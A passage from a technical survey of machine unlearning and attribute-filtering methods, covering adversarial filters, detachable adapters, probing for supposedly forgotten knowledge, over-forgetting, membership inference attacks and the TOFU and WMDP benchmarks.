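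| Score of a review | Author | 57.8 → 56.8 | 33.1 → 27.3 | 15.9 |
| Identity from a face | Whether two faces come from one photo | 77.3 → 52.0 | 88.0 → 70.0 | 68.5 |

On the medical records, filtering lowered task accuracy by four points and hid almost nothing about the patients' ages. Filtering brought the probe's accuracy on the attribute close to guessing only in the last row, where the model also lost a third of its accuracy at recognising faces. Song and Shmatikov note that an earlier study reported much less leakage after filtering because its probe was logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary the filter was trained against.

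They conclude that filtered models either fail at their task or still leak. One of their own results does not quite fit this conclusion. A second filtering method, which penalises an estimate of mutual information instead of using an adversary, reduced accuracy at naming the exact scene to 2.3%, against 1.4% for guessing. Accuracy at telling indoor from outdoor scenes fell by only 1.6 points. On the other datasets, this method either left much more leakage or, on the photos, made the model fail at its task.

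Song and Shmatikov also built a stronger attack. The attacker trains a separate model to recognise the attribute, then trains a small network to convert filtered activations into activations like that model's, and probes the result. This raised the accuracy of predicting race from filtered faces to 59.4%, up from 53.3% and close to the 62.2% without filtering. The conversion cannot add information about a face's race, by the data-processing inequality, so the first probe must have missed some of the information that remained after filtering.

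Two of their other experiments bear on what to train a filter against and where to put it. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and a probe could still tell four races apart with about 61% accuracy. No one could have trained a filter against race on that data, because race never varied in it. They also found that filtering an individual inner layer could make that layer less useful to an attacker, but other layers often stayed informative. Filtering the first layer at full strength reduced task accuracy by 45 points.

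### Filters in detachable adapters

The early experiments trained the filter as part of the model. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, instead put the filter in adapters on a frozen BERT model so that users could switch it off. For example, a search engine should probably ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but may need it for "earliest pregnancy symptoms".

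They first train a task adapter to do the main job, such as predicting professions. They then train a debiasing adapter for each attribute, using only the reversed gradient from an adversary. Finally, they freeze the adapters and train a fusion layer on the task and the adversary together. This layer takes a weighted average of the adapters' outputs. Using the task adapter's output instead of the fusion layer's restores the unfiltered behaviour. On the standard-size BERT, the system has about 25 million trainable weights, compared with 110 million for ordinary fine-tuning.

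Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replaced the switch with a dial. After each block, a small network computes a value $v$ for each number $h$ in the activation, and the gate multiplies $h$ by

$$g = 1 - \frac{\log_2(\omega+1)}{1+e^{v}}.$$

The user sets $\omega$ between 0 and 1. When $\omega = 0$, every gate equals 1 and the activation passes through unchanged. When $\omega = 1$, each gate has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on $v$. Masoudian and colleagues trained the gates only at $\omega = 1$, but leakage fell steadily as they increased $\omega$.

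Both groups trained fresh nonlinear probes, and the table gives the results on BERT. The scores are averaged over the classes, so a probe can't score well by always predicting the largest class. The "Before" scores are for an adapter trained only for the task.

| Hidden attribute and task | Guessing | Kumar and colleagues, before → after | Masoudian and colleagues, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
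| Gender, professions from biographies | 50 | 67.8 → 58.9 | 67.0 → 58.7 |
| Race, hate speech in tweets | 50 | 95.9 → 73.5 | 93.3 → 67.5 |
| Gender, mentions in tweets | 50 | 70.0 → 51.6 | 70.7 → 55.3 |
| Age group, mentions in tweets | 20 | 42.9 → 22.0 | 42.4 → 21.3 |

Filtering did not reduce task accuracy in any of these experiments. On the biographies, for example, Kumar and colleagues' model predicted professions with 84.8% accuracy before filtering and 84.9% after. Fine-tuning all of BERT against an adversary left about as much leakage (58.4% for gender and 73.0% for race) as their detachable version. Keeping the original weights frozen therefore seems to add little leakage on this test.

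Race was by far the hardest attribute to hide. This may be because the labels come from a statistical model that infers race from the dialect of the tweets, so the words largely determine the label. The two columns are not quite comparable, because Kumar and colleagues report the best of five probes, which is the more cautious choice, while Masoudian and colleagues report the average of five.

The gate results are also weaker evidence about adding a layer to a finished model, because in these classification tests Masoudian and colleagues trained the gates in alternation with the weights that perform the task. They added gates to a finished model in a search experiment, but measured how gender-neutral the search results were, without probing the activations. Since $g$ is always above zero, a gate can shrink a number but never change its sign, so any gender information in the signs of the activation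 reaching the last gate remains afterwards.

### Language models that no longer give the answer

More recent probing studies examine knowledge a model has supposedly forgotten. Most test unlearning methods that change the weights, but they are relevant to added layers because they distinguish what a model outputs from what its activations contain.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that after each of four unlearning methods, image models identified the forgotten class with an accuracy of only 0% to 0.02%, but linear probes on the same models' activations recognised it 70% to 83% of the time. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) traces this gap to the final classifier, whose weights had changed while the activations below it still represented the forgotten classes. The probe scores need to be compared with those from a model retrained without the forgotten class, because a probe can recognise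 a class from general features such as fur or wheels.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how information can stay hidden in a language model in the same way. The model's final classifier multiplies the last activation $R$ by a matrix $W$, then converts the resulting token scores into probabilities. Those probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If $Wv$ has the same value in every entry for some direction $v$, moving $R$ along $v$ changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities the same. $R$ can therefore carry information along $v$ that does not affect the model's output.

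To look for such information, they trained generative probes. At each layer they attached a copy of the model's own output matrix and trained it to answer questions from the forget set using that layer's activations. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. One test question, about news articles the model was supposed to forget, asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. After unlearning with a common method, the model answered 2004. A probe a few layers below the output gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the probes generally recovered more information than the models gave in their own answers.

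The results depended heavily on the kind of probe. On questions about hazardous biology, a method that scrambles activations had looked safe when tested with linear probes that only had to choose between multiple-choice answers, but Reisizadeh and colleagues' generative probes recovered much more from it. However, a generative probe could learn from the training questions what typical answers look like, so judging its score fairly also requires the same probe's score on a model that never saw the material.

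Reisizadeh and colleagues then returned to adversarial training. Their method, PARS, trains generative probes at several layers and changes the model's weights to make even the best of those probes fail. A new probe then answered the stag-party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies". PARS modestly reduced leakage in the model's own answers. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question in a benchmark about invented authors, the leakage score was 73.7 with PARS, 75.9 with the best competing method and 84.3 with no unlearning.

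### Interpreting a probe's score

A probe that scores well on new examples may still not have found what the researcher was looking for. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal that it has memorised a passage, such as the text of a software licence. They trained a linear probe to separate several memorised passages from paraphrases, then tested it on a passage it had not seen. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, a language model, the control probe scored about 80%. Without the control, a researcher would have mistaken much of the first probe's score for evidence of memorisation.

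The memorised passages scored higher than the control on every model. But part of the difference appeared even in a version of the small model Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. The average difference was 0.19 for this version and 0.32 for the trained one. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of the trained model and in the first layer of the random one, so training had clearly contributed to the difference.

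Detecting information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Rupa and Andy took the direction their probe used to detect memorisation and removed it from the residual stream at one layer. At that layer, the probe's advantage over the control fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the memorised passages, and the probability of each token fell by at most about 11%. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal.

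Showing that information affects a model's output requires changing that information and checking whether the output changes. Simai and colleagues did this with the decoder from their nonlinear eraser, which can rebuild an activation with a different value of the concept. They trained it on toxicity labels for the last-layer activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and shifted each activation from "toxic" towards "non-toxic" as the model generated text. The average toxicity of the text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text stayed almost as close to the prompt's topic.

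Low probe accuracy can also mislead. Rupa and Andy trained a low-rank adapter to remove the difference between memorised and paraphrased passages along the probe's direction, refitting the probe during training. The adapter made each memorised token about 26 times less likely on average. At the deepest layer, a fresh linear probe then classified every unseen passage wrongly. Reversing that probe's answers gives 100% accuracy, so its score of 0% does not mean perfect erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report the higher of the accuracy and its complement.

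They also gave the attacker eight kinds of probe. The best probe scored 0.896 on the last token's activation, which the adapter had trained on, compared with 0.955 without the adapter. When the attacker averaged the activations over all the tokens instead, the best score was 0.979. Retraining the adapter on such averages lowered a linear probe's score to 0.548 at one middle layer, but the best nonlinear probe still scored 0.789. These experiments used only a handful of passages. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best linear score across five layers still reached 0.929 or more in one shuffle out of twenty, so scores around 0.9 are weak evidence in either direction.

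A probe's failure is stronger evidence that information is missing if the same probe succeeds at a comparable task. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to encode images of the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its activation and 5 to 9 in the other. A separate decoder, trained on the second half alone, could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. Its success on 5 to 9 makes poor training an unlikely explanation for the failure. However, the experiment used only one decoder and a simple dataset, and the network was built from the start to keep the digits apart.

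## Deletion experiments compared with retraining

If a model is small enough, researchers can retrain it without the forget set and compare the result with the model that has a sanitising layer. They need this comparison because the right accuracy on forgotten examples is often well above zero. A model that never saw a film review will usually still classify it correctly because it has learned from thousands of others. Chen and Yang made this comparison for their unlearning layers in 2023, and Almudévar and Ortega made it in 2026 for their layer in image models.

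### Chen and Yang's unlearning layers

Chen and Yang fine-tuned T5 on a task, froze it, and inserted adapters after its feed-forward networks. They trained only the adapters, about 0.5% of the parameters. The model with adapters (the student) is trained to match the predictions of the original model (the teacher) on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set.

Let $F(x)$ be the teacher's predicted probabilities for input $x$, and $F_W(x)$ the student's when the adapters have weights $W$. Let $R$ be the retain set and $D$ the forget set. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first term of the loss is

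$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \alpha \sum_{x\in R} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F_W(x)\big) \;-\; \sum_{x\in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F_W(x)\big).$$

Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign favours disagreement on the forget set. The second term is the ordinary task loss $\ell$ on retained examples with their correct labels $y$:

$$L_{\mathrm{task}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in R} \ell\big(F_W(x),\,y\big).$$

The third term concerns the text itself. T5 first learned language by filling in words that its developers had hidden. Chen and Yang hide words in the forgotten examples and reverse the sign of the usual loss, so that the student gets worse at filling them in:

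$$L_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_{x\in D} \ell_{\mathrm{mask}}\big(F_W(x)\big).$$

The full loss is $L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{task}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{LM}}$. The values $\alpha = 0.8$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ came from a search.

The first two terms come from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, in which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) used them to change a model's own weights. They found that the loss oscillated when they trained on the retained and forgotten data at once, because moving towards the teacher on some examples interfered with moving away from it on others, so they alternated between the two sets. Chen and Yang do the same, repeating one full pass over the retained data followed by one over the forgotten data.

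The two terms with a minus sign have no lower limit. They keep falling as the student gives less probability to the teacher's answers and to the hidden words, and neither depends on what a retrained model would predict. Training can therefore easily push these probabilities below those of a retrained model.

### Over-forgetting

In the main experiment, T5-base (the smaller of the two versions) had learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using 20,000 reviews from IMDB. Chen and Yang deleted 100 of these reviews (0.5%), choosing them by the names of films, actors and directors they mentioned.

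| Model | Accuracy on test reviews | Accuracy on retained reviews | Accuracy on deleted reviews | Error at filling in hidden words of deleted reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2% | 100% | 100% | 1.46 | – |
| Retrained | 92.8% | 100% | 92.5% | 1.52 | 6,685 s |
| With unlearning layers | 93.0% | 100% | 65.7% | 1.78 | 1,200 s |

Chen and Yang treat lower accuracy on the deleted reviews as better, and by that measure their layers do much better than retraining. But the model retrained without those reviews still classifies 92.5% of them correctly. The model with the added layers misclassifies about 27 more of every 100 deleted reviews than the retrained model does, which is over-forgetting. Over-forgetting also affected the hidden words, where the layers raised the error by 0.32, compared with 0.06 for retraining.

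Over-forgetting can expose the people who asked for deletion. The model with the added layers misclassifies about 34% of deleted reviews but only 7% of test reviews. If someone knows that a review is favourable and the model classifies it as unfavourable, the error is evidence that the review was deleted. Kurmanji and colleagues had already warned that unusually poor performance on an example can reveal that a developer unlearned it.

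There may also be damage that the 93.0% on test reviews does not reflect, because Chen and Yang replaced all names in those reviews with special tokens. If the layers had learned to misjudge any review mentioning a particular actor, the test would not have detected it. The equivalent for the hospital would be a model that wrote worse notes for patients who shared a surname with someone who had withdrawn consent.

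Removing the loss terms one at a time shows that $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ causes the overshoot. Without it, accuracy on the deleted reviews was 90.8%, close to the retrained model's 92.5%. Chen and Yang count this as a failure to forget. Dropping the term also lowered accuracy on test reviews to 91.4%, so it isn't a good remedy.

The overshoot was smaller when the task was summarising conversations. Chen and Yang scored each summary by how many words it shared with a human-written one. After they deleted 0.5% of the data, T5-base's score on the deleted conversations fell from 70.2 to 38.4 with the layers and to 42.4 with retraining. The retrained model also scored low because a model that has not seen a conversation's human-written summary is unlikely to reproduce its wording.

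For some purposes, a model should move as far as possible from the forgotten data. Chen and Yang gave 10% of the reviews the wrong label, trained a model on them, and then deleted the mislabelled reviews. The original model reproduced 91.2% of the wrong labels, the retrained model 12.6% and the model with added layers 5.0%. Adding the layers also raised accuracy on test reviews from 91.8% to 93.0%, compared with 92.5% for retraining. Because there were only two labels, moving the model away from a wrong label moved it towards the right one. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the definition of forgetting should depend on the application, and that for privacy the target should be the retrained model's error.

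They also proposed rewinding, a way to reach that target without retraining. The developer saves a copy of the model after every pass and sets aside unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. At the end of training, the developer measures the model's error on the unseen examples, then goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. Chen and Yang adopted the alternating schedule but not rewinding. Rewinding would be easy to add to their method, since each saved copy need only contain the adapters.

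### Merging layers from successive requests

Deletion requests arrive over time. Chen and Yang train a separate layer for each request and then merge the layers into one. For request $i$, let $W_i$ be the layer's weight matrix and let the rows of $X_i$ be the activations that the deleted examples produce just before the layer. The merged layer $W_m$ should give nearly the same outputs on each deleted set as the layer trained for it:

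$$\min_{W_m} \sum_i \lVert X_i W_m - X_i W_i \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\,(W_m - W_i) = 0$, and therefore

$$W_m = \Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i G_i W_i, \qquad G_i = X_i^{\top} X_i .$$

The merged weight is a weighted average of the layers' weights, and computing it requires no further training. If activations had only one dimension, with $G_1 = 9$ and $G_2 = 1$, the merged weight would be $0.9\,W_1 + 0.1\,W_2$. With many dimensions, each layer has the most weight in the directions where its own deleted data produce large activations.

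After three requests, each to delete 1% of the reviews, the merged layer had 92.4% accuracy on test reviews and 60.8% on deleted ones. A single, continually trained layer scored 91.0% and 64.2%, and the retrained model scored 91.3% and 90.0%. Merging therefore preserved general accuracy better than the single layer did, but moved accuracy on the deleted reviews further from the retrained model's.

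To merge layers later, the developer has to keep $G_i$, a matrix computed from the deleted data. Chen and Yang present this as a privacy advantage because the developer doesn't keep the data itself. The amount of protection depends on how many activations went into the matrix. With a single activation $x$, the matrix is $xx^{\top}$. Its diagonal contains the square of every number in $x$, and the other entries give the relative signs, so anyone who has the matrix can recover $x$ except for its overall sign. Larger deletions mix many activations, which makes individual ones harder to separate, but the matrix still contains information about the deleted data. A hospital that had to erase everything derived from a patient's file might have to delete $G_i$ too, and could then no longer use this formula for the next request.

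### Membership inference

Membership inference is a more sensitive way than accuracy to detect whether a record was in a model's training data, because it also uses the model's confidence. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the standard test as a game in which a challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one from the same population. The attacker computes a score for the record and answers "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. Over many rounds, an attacker who learns nothing from the model is right half the time.

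Confidence alone makes a poor score, because some records are easy for any model. Suppose a model gives the correct label of a clear photograph of a cat a probability of 0.97, and that of a blurred one 0.96. Reference models, which the attacker trains on other samples from the same population, average 0.96 on the clear photograph and 0.40 on the blurred one. The blurred photograph is then much more likely to have been in the training set. Zarifzadeh and colleagues' attack, RMIA, computes the ratio

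$$\rho(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{\bar p(x)},$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model under attack gives to the correct label and $\bar p(x)$ is an average over reference models. In the example, the ratios are about 1.01 and 2.4. The score of $x$ is the share of random records $z$ from the population for which $\rho(x) \ge \gamma\,\rho(z)$, where $\gamma$ is at least 1.

After unlearning, the attacker tries to distinguish the unlearned records from records the model was never trained on. The developer succeeds if the attacker can only guess. A very low membership score is no better than a high one, because either can reveal which records were unlearned. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) found extremely low scores after methods that train a model to give wrong labels to forgotten examples, and warned of a "Streisand effect" in which trying to hide the examples makes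 them easier to notice.

How well unlearning appears to work depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to test it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, trained 256 image models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model. With so many models, they could estimate, for each photograph, how a model behaves after unlearning it and how it would behave if it had never seen it. Against the best methods, including Kurmanji and colleagues', a common attack that applies one rule to all photographs was right less than 55% of the time. The attack tailored to each photograph beat guessing by a margin two to three times as large.

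They also saw over-forgetting happen during training. In one experiment, they further trained the language model PaLM 2 to unlearn 100 random strings it had memorised. The strings were hardest to detect after two passes, then became easier to detect again, and by the tenth pass they were as exposed as before unlearning. Different records reached their best point at different times, which limits rewinding because it picks one stopping point for the whole forget set. Unlearning could also expose records that nobody had asked to delete. With one method on CIFAR-10, nearly 70% of the retained photographs became easier to detect. None of these methods adds a layer, but Chen and Yang's layers learn from much the same loss as Kurmanji and colleagues' method, so they probably share its problems.

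Chen and Yang's membership test was weak. In an experiment that deleted 1% of the data, they trained a classifier to tell retained reviews from deleted ones using the activations after T5's final layer. It was right 54.2% of the time on the original model, 55.0% on the retrained one and 56.6% on the model with unlearning layers. They concluded that nobody could easily identify the deleted reviews. A much simpler attack does better if the attacker knows the correct label of each review. With the layers, the model classified all retained reviews correctly but only 64.4% of the deleted ones. An attacker who answers "deleted" whenever the model is wrong would therefore be right on all the retained reviews and 35.6% of the deleted ones, an average of 67.8%. The same rule would score 54.2% against the retrained model.

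### Representation Unlearning

Almudévar and Ortega add a layer $f$ that receives the activation $z$ just before an image model's final classifier. The layer is trained to leave the activations of retained images unchanged and to move those of forgotten images to the average activation of the training data. This fixed target avoids an open-ended push away from the original model.

They derive this from two conditions on mutual information. The layer's output $Z'$ should carry no information about the forgotten images, so $I(Z';X_f) = 0$, and it should lose nothing about the retained ones, which they write as $I(Z';Z\mid X_r) = 0$. To get a loss they can compute, they treat the layer as if it added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each number in its output. For any fixed reference distribution $r$,

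$$I(Z';X_f) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z'\mid x_f)\,\|\,p(z')\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z'\mid x_f)\,\|\,r(z')\big),$$

because the right-hand side is larger by $\mathrm{KL}(p(z')\,\|\,r(z'))$, which is never negative. For $r$ they choose the distribution that results from picking a random training image, taking its activation and adding the noise. This is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each image. The KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from the mixture is at most the average divergence from its components. Between two Gaussians with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. The forgetting loss is therefore

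$$L_f = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z_f) - z\rVert^2,$$

where $z_f$ is the activation of a random forgotten image and $z$ that of a random training image. The same steps applied to the second condition give the retention loss

$$L_r = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z_r) - z_r\rVert^2 .$$

Writing $\bar z$ for the average activation, the forgetting loss splits into two parts:

$$L_f = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z_f) - \bar z\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \bar z\rVert^2 .$$

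The layer does not affect the second part, so minimising $L_f$ moves forgotten activations towards $\bar z$. The total loss is $L_r + \beta L_f$, and Almudévar and Ortega set $\beta = 0.001$.

This would remove information if the layer really added the noise. A single Gaussian centred on $\bar z$ could also serve as the reference distribution, which would reduce the bound to the first part of $L_f$. That part is zero when every forgotten activation lands exactly on the average. But the noise appears only in the derivation. The published algorithm outputs $f(z)$ itself, and the bound fails for a deterministic layer. Suppose the layer shrinks the distance of 5,000 forgotten images from the average to a thousandth of its original value. The first part of the loss falls to a millionth of its former value, but the outputs identify the images as well as before, because shrinking alone removes no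 information. Adding the noise when the model runs would restore the guarantee, but it would also blur the retained images.

The retention condition has a different problem in that every possible layer satisfies it, including one that outputs only zeros. This is because an image completely determines its activation $Z$ in this set-up, so there is nothing left to learn about $Z$ once the image is given. $L_r$ is still a sensible loss, but it only penalises changes to retained activations and doesn't follow from the information condition in any useful way.

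The variant that needs only the forget set relies on neural collapse. Late in training, the activations of each class tend to gather around a single point, which lines up with the final classifier's weight vector for that class, $w_c$. Almudévar and Ortega use these vectors in place of the missing images:

$$L_r = \frac{1}{2N_r}\sum_c N_r^c\,\lVert f(w_c) - w_c\rVert^2, \qquad L_f = \frac{1}{2N}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_c N^c\,\lVert f(z_f) - w_c\rVert^2 .$$

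Here $N^c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, $N_r^c$ is the number of those that remain after the deletion, and $N$ and $N_r$ are the corresponding totals across all classes. The standard version uses a linear layer, while this version uses a small network with one hidden layer. It does not need to process the retained images, so on the largest dataset it was 757 times as fast as retraining.

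The substitution works best where the collapse is nearly complete. Assigning each training image to the nearest class average gave the same result as the classifier 99.96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93.6% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With poor substitutes, this variant still forgets, but it loses accuracy on the classes it should retain. When the researchers added increasing noise to the vectors $w_c$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 93.2% to 71.5%, while accuracy on the forgotten class stayed low.

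### Whole classes and random records

Almudévar and Ortega tested two kinds of deletion. In the first, they deleted one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, five of the 100 in CIFAR-100 and ten of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. In the second, they deleted a random 10% of the training images and attacked the resulting model with RMIA. In the table, the class rows give accuracy on test images, first for the forgotten classes and then for the retained ones. All figures are percentages.

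| Deletion and dataset | Original | Retrained | Layer | Layer trained on forget set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 / 93.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 | 1.9 / 93.5 | 4.0 / 93.2 |
| Classes, CIFAR-100 | 71.2 / 73.8 | 1.1 / 74.4 | 0.2 / 73.4 | 0.2 / 69.3 |
| Classes, Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 / 59.7 | 0.0 / 59.7 | 0.6 / 58.7 | 0.5 / 51.6 |
| Random images, CIFAR-10 (RMIA) | 58.0 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
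| Random images, CIFAR-100 (RMIA) | 70.5 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Random images, Tiny ImageNet (RMIA) | 79.2 | 73.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 |

The layer appears to work very well for removing whole classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 71.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the others fell by only 0.4 points.

Zero accuracy on a deleted class is easy to achieve, however. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, point out that a developer can get it by deleting the classifier's output for that class, which leaves every activation in the network unchanged. They prove more generally that, for any model, someone can build another that gives identical outputs on every input but also carries all the original model's features in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. Any score that depends only on outputs will therefore be the same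 for both. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) also argues for looking inside the network, and proposes estimating the mutual information between activations and labels at each layer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare an edited model's activations with those of several retrained models, which shows both what the edit failed to remove and where it removed too much. They used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3, and trained five networks without that digit for comparison. Almost every method cut accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe. Networks edited with gradient-based methods relearned the digit more easily than the retrained networks learned it. Edits that removed selected directions from one layer's activations, much as a linear sanitising layer might,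 erased more than retraining would have.

Almudévar and Ortega judged forgetting only from the model's outputs, so nobody knows how their layer would do on this test. It may over-forget. A model retrained without lorries would probably call most of them cars, but their loss moves lorries to the average of all classes, which is likely to produce an uncertain answer. They also measured how far the model's predictions were from the retrained model's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. After class deletion, the distance fell from 1.97 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10, but only from 2.31 to 1.80 on Tiny ImageNet. Two retrained models would also differ somewhat from each other, and comparing them would show how much of the remaining distance matters.

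The layer had much less effect for random images. On CIFAR-10 the membership score fell from 58.0 to 57.7, while retraining brought it to 54.2. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 70.5 to 70.9, which is within the variation between runs. The layer closed much of the gap only on Tiny ImageNet, where it lowered the score by 3.6 points, compared with 6.2 for retraining. On all three datasets, the variant trained on the forget set alone came closer to retraining.

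The loss itself explains most of this. The original model trained on the forgotten and the retained images in the same way, so a random sample of them has no common feature that sets it apart. If both sets of activations follow the same distribution, the layer that minimises $L_r + \beta L_f$ is

$$f(z) = \frac{z + \beta\,\bar z}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, the layer moves every activation 0.1% of the way to the average, whether the image is forgotten or retained. To do better, it would have to memorise which images are on the forget list. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about edits that remove directions, which have "nothing real to remove" when the forget set is a random sample. In one of their tests, such an edit moved the forgotten examples away from the retrained model. In another, removing directions computed from random retained images changed the forgotten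 ones almost as much, so the edit mostly lowered the model's confidence everywhere. A general drop in confidence could also explain the improvement on Tiny ImageNet. Running the attack on retained images as well would settle whether it does, since their scores should stay high if the layer targets the forgotten ones.

Increasing $\beta$ does not help. On CIFAR-10, a value of 0.1 lowered the membership score to about 50, but it also cut accuracy on the retained training images from 100% to between 12% and 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The formula above predicts a much smaller effect, so the code may weight the two terms differently from the published equations.

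The scores also need careful reading, because the retrained models did not score 50. An attack that scores 73.0 on images the model never saw must be detecting something besides membership. Almudévar and Ortega attribute this to differences between the training and test images, so they use the retrained model's score as the target. Hayes and colleagues' tailored attack might separate the methods more clearly.

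The hospital's problem is more like deleting random images than deleting whole classes, because patients who withdraw consent have the same illnesses as those who stay.

### Comparing the model before and after

Even perfect deletion can reveal who asked for it if an attacker has both versions of the model. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed this by comparing models before and after a deletion, and reported an AUROC of 0.89 for finding the deleted record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple models for which their deletion method gives exactly the retrained model. An attacker who saw only the new model did no better than guessing. An attacker with both versions detected deleted records with an AUROC of 0.953 when the researchers deleted 250 records at once, and 0.9998 when they deleted one.

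Comparing a model's outputs before and after deletion is easier with a detachable layer than with retraining, because the original model stays in use underneath. If a bank offers one product with the layer and another without it, a customer with access to both can send each the same record and look for differences. Over-forgetting makes those differences larger. With language models, an attacker may not need the version without the layer, because Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that a model's refusals on forgotten topics can reveal what its developer tried to remove.

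## Question-answering benchmarks on language models

Developers of large language models rarely have a retrained model to compare with, so researchers mostly test forgetting by questioning the sanitised model. Work on sanitising layers relies heavily on three question sets: TOFU, about invented authors; WMDP, about hazardous science; and MMLU, which tests general knowledge to show what else the model has lost.

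### What the benchmarks measure

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses fictional authors to provide the retrained model that is otherwise missing. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, in tasks called forget01, forget05 and forget10. The original model's training data cannot have included these authors, so fine-tuning that model on only the remaining authors gives a proper retrained model with little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

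The simplest score is ROUGE-L, which here measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. Successful removal should still leave a score well above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on any of the authors, presumably because the answers are full sentences that repeat words from the question.

A model may also stop giving an answer while still considering it the likeliest one. To detect this, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question:

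$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the correct answer, reworded}},$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. Suppose the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. If the model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.6 and the wrong genres an average of 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. A model that knew nothing about her would tend to score nearer 1.

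The benchmark's main measure, forget quality, compares the truth ratios of the sanitised model with those of the retrained model. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value below 0.05 means that the distributions differ significantly. A second measure, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a single score near zero makes model utility close to zero.

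Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can score well on forget quality, because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With $n$ questions and a gap of $D$, it is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$, so a gap of 0.3 gives 0.055 on the 40 questions of forget01 but $3 \times 10^{-8}$ on the 200 questions of forget05.

TOFU covers only knowledge that a model acquired in a short, recent round of fine-tuning. This resembles the hospital's problem, since the vendor fine-tuned the model on discharge summaries. It is much less like removing knowledge about pathogens, which a model picks up from many documents during its original training.

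To test models for hazardous knowledge, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions written by experts on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material that leads up to or borders on the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers removed any that seemed too sensitive to publish. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the released set. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The tester records whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, rather than reading text the model generates.

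Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. But a low score is informative only if the model can still take a multiple-choice test. Wang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the language model Zephyr-7B, training it to do badly on the forget set. Its score on the biology questions fell to 24.7%, but its MMLU score also fell, to 24.3%, so it was guessing on both tests.

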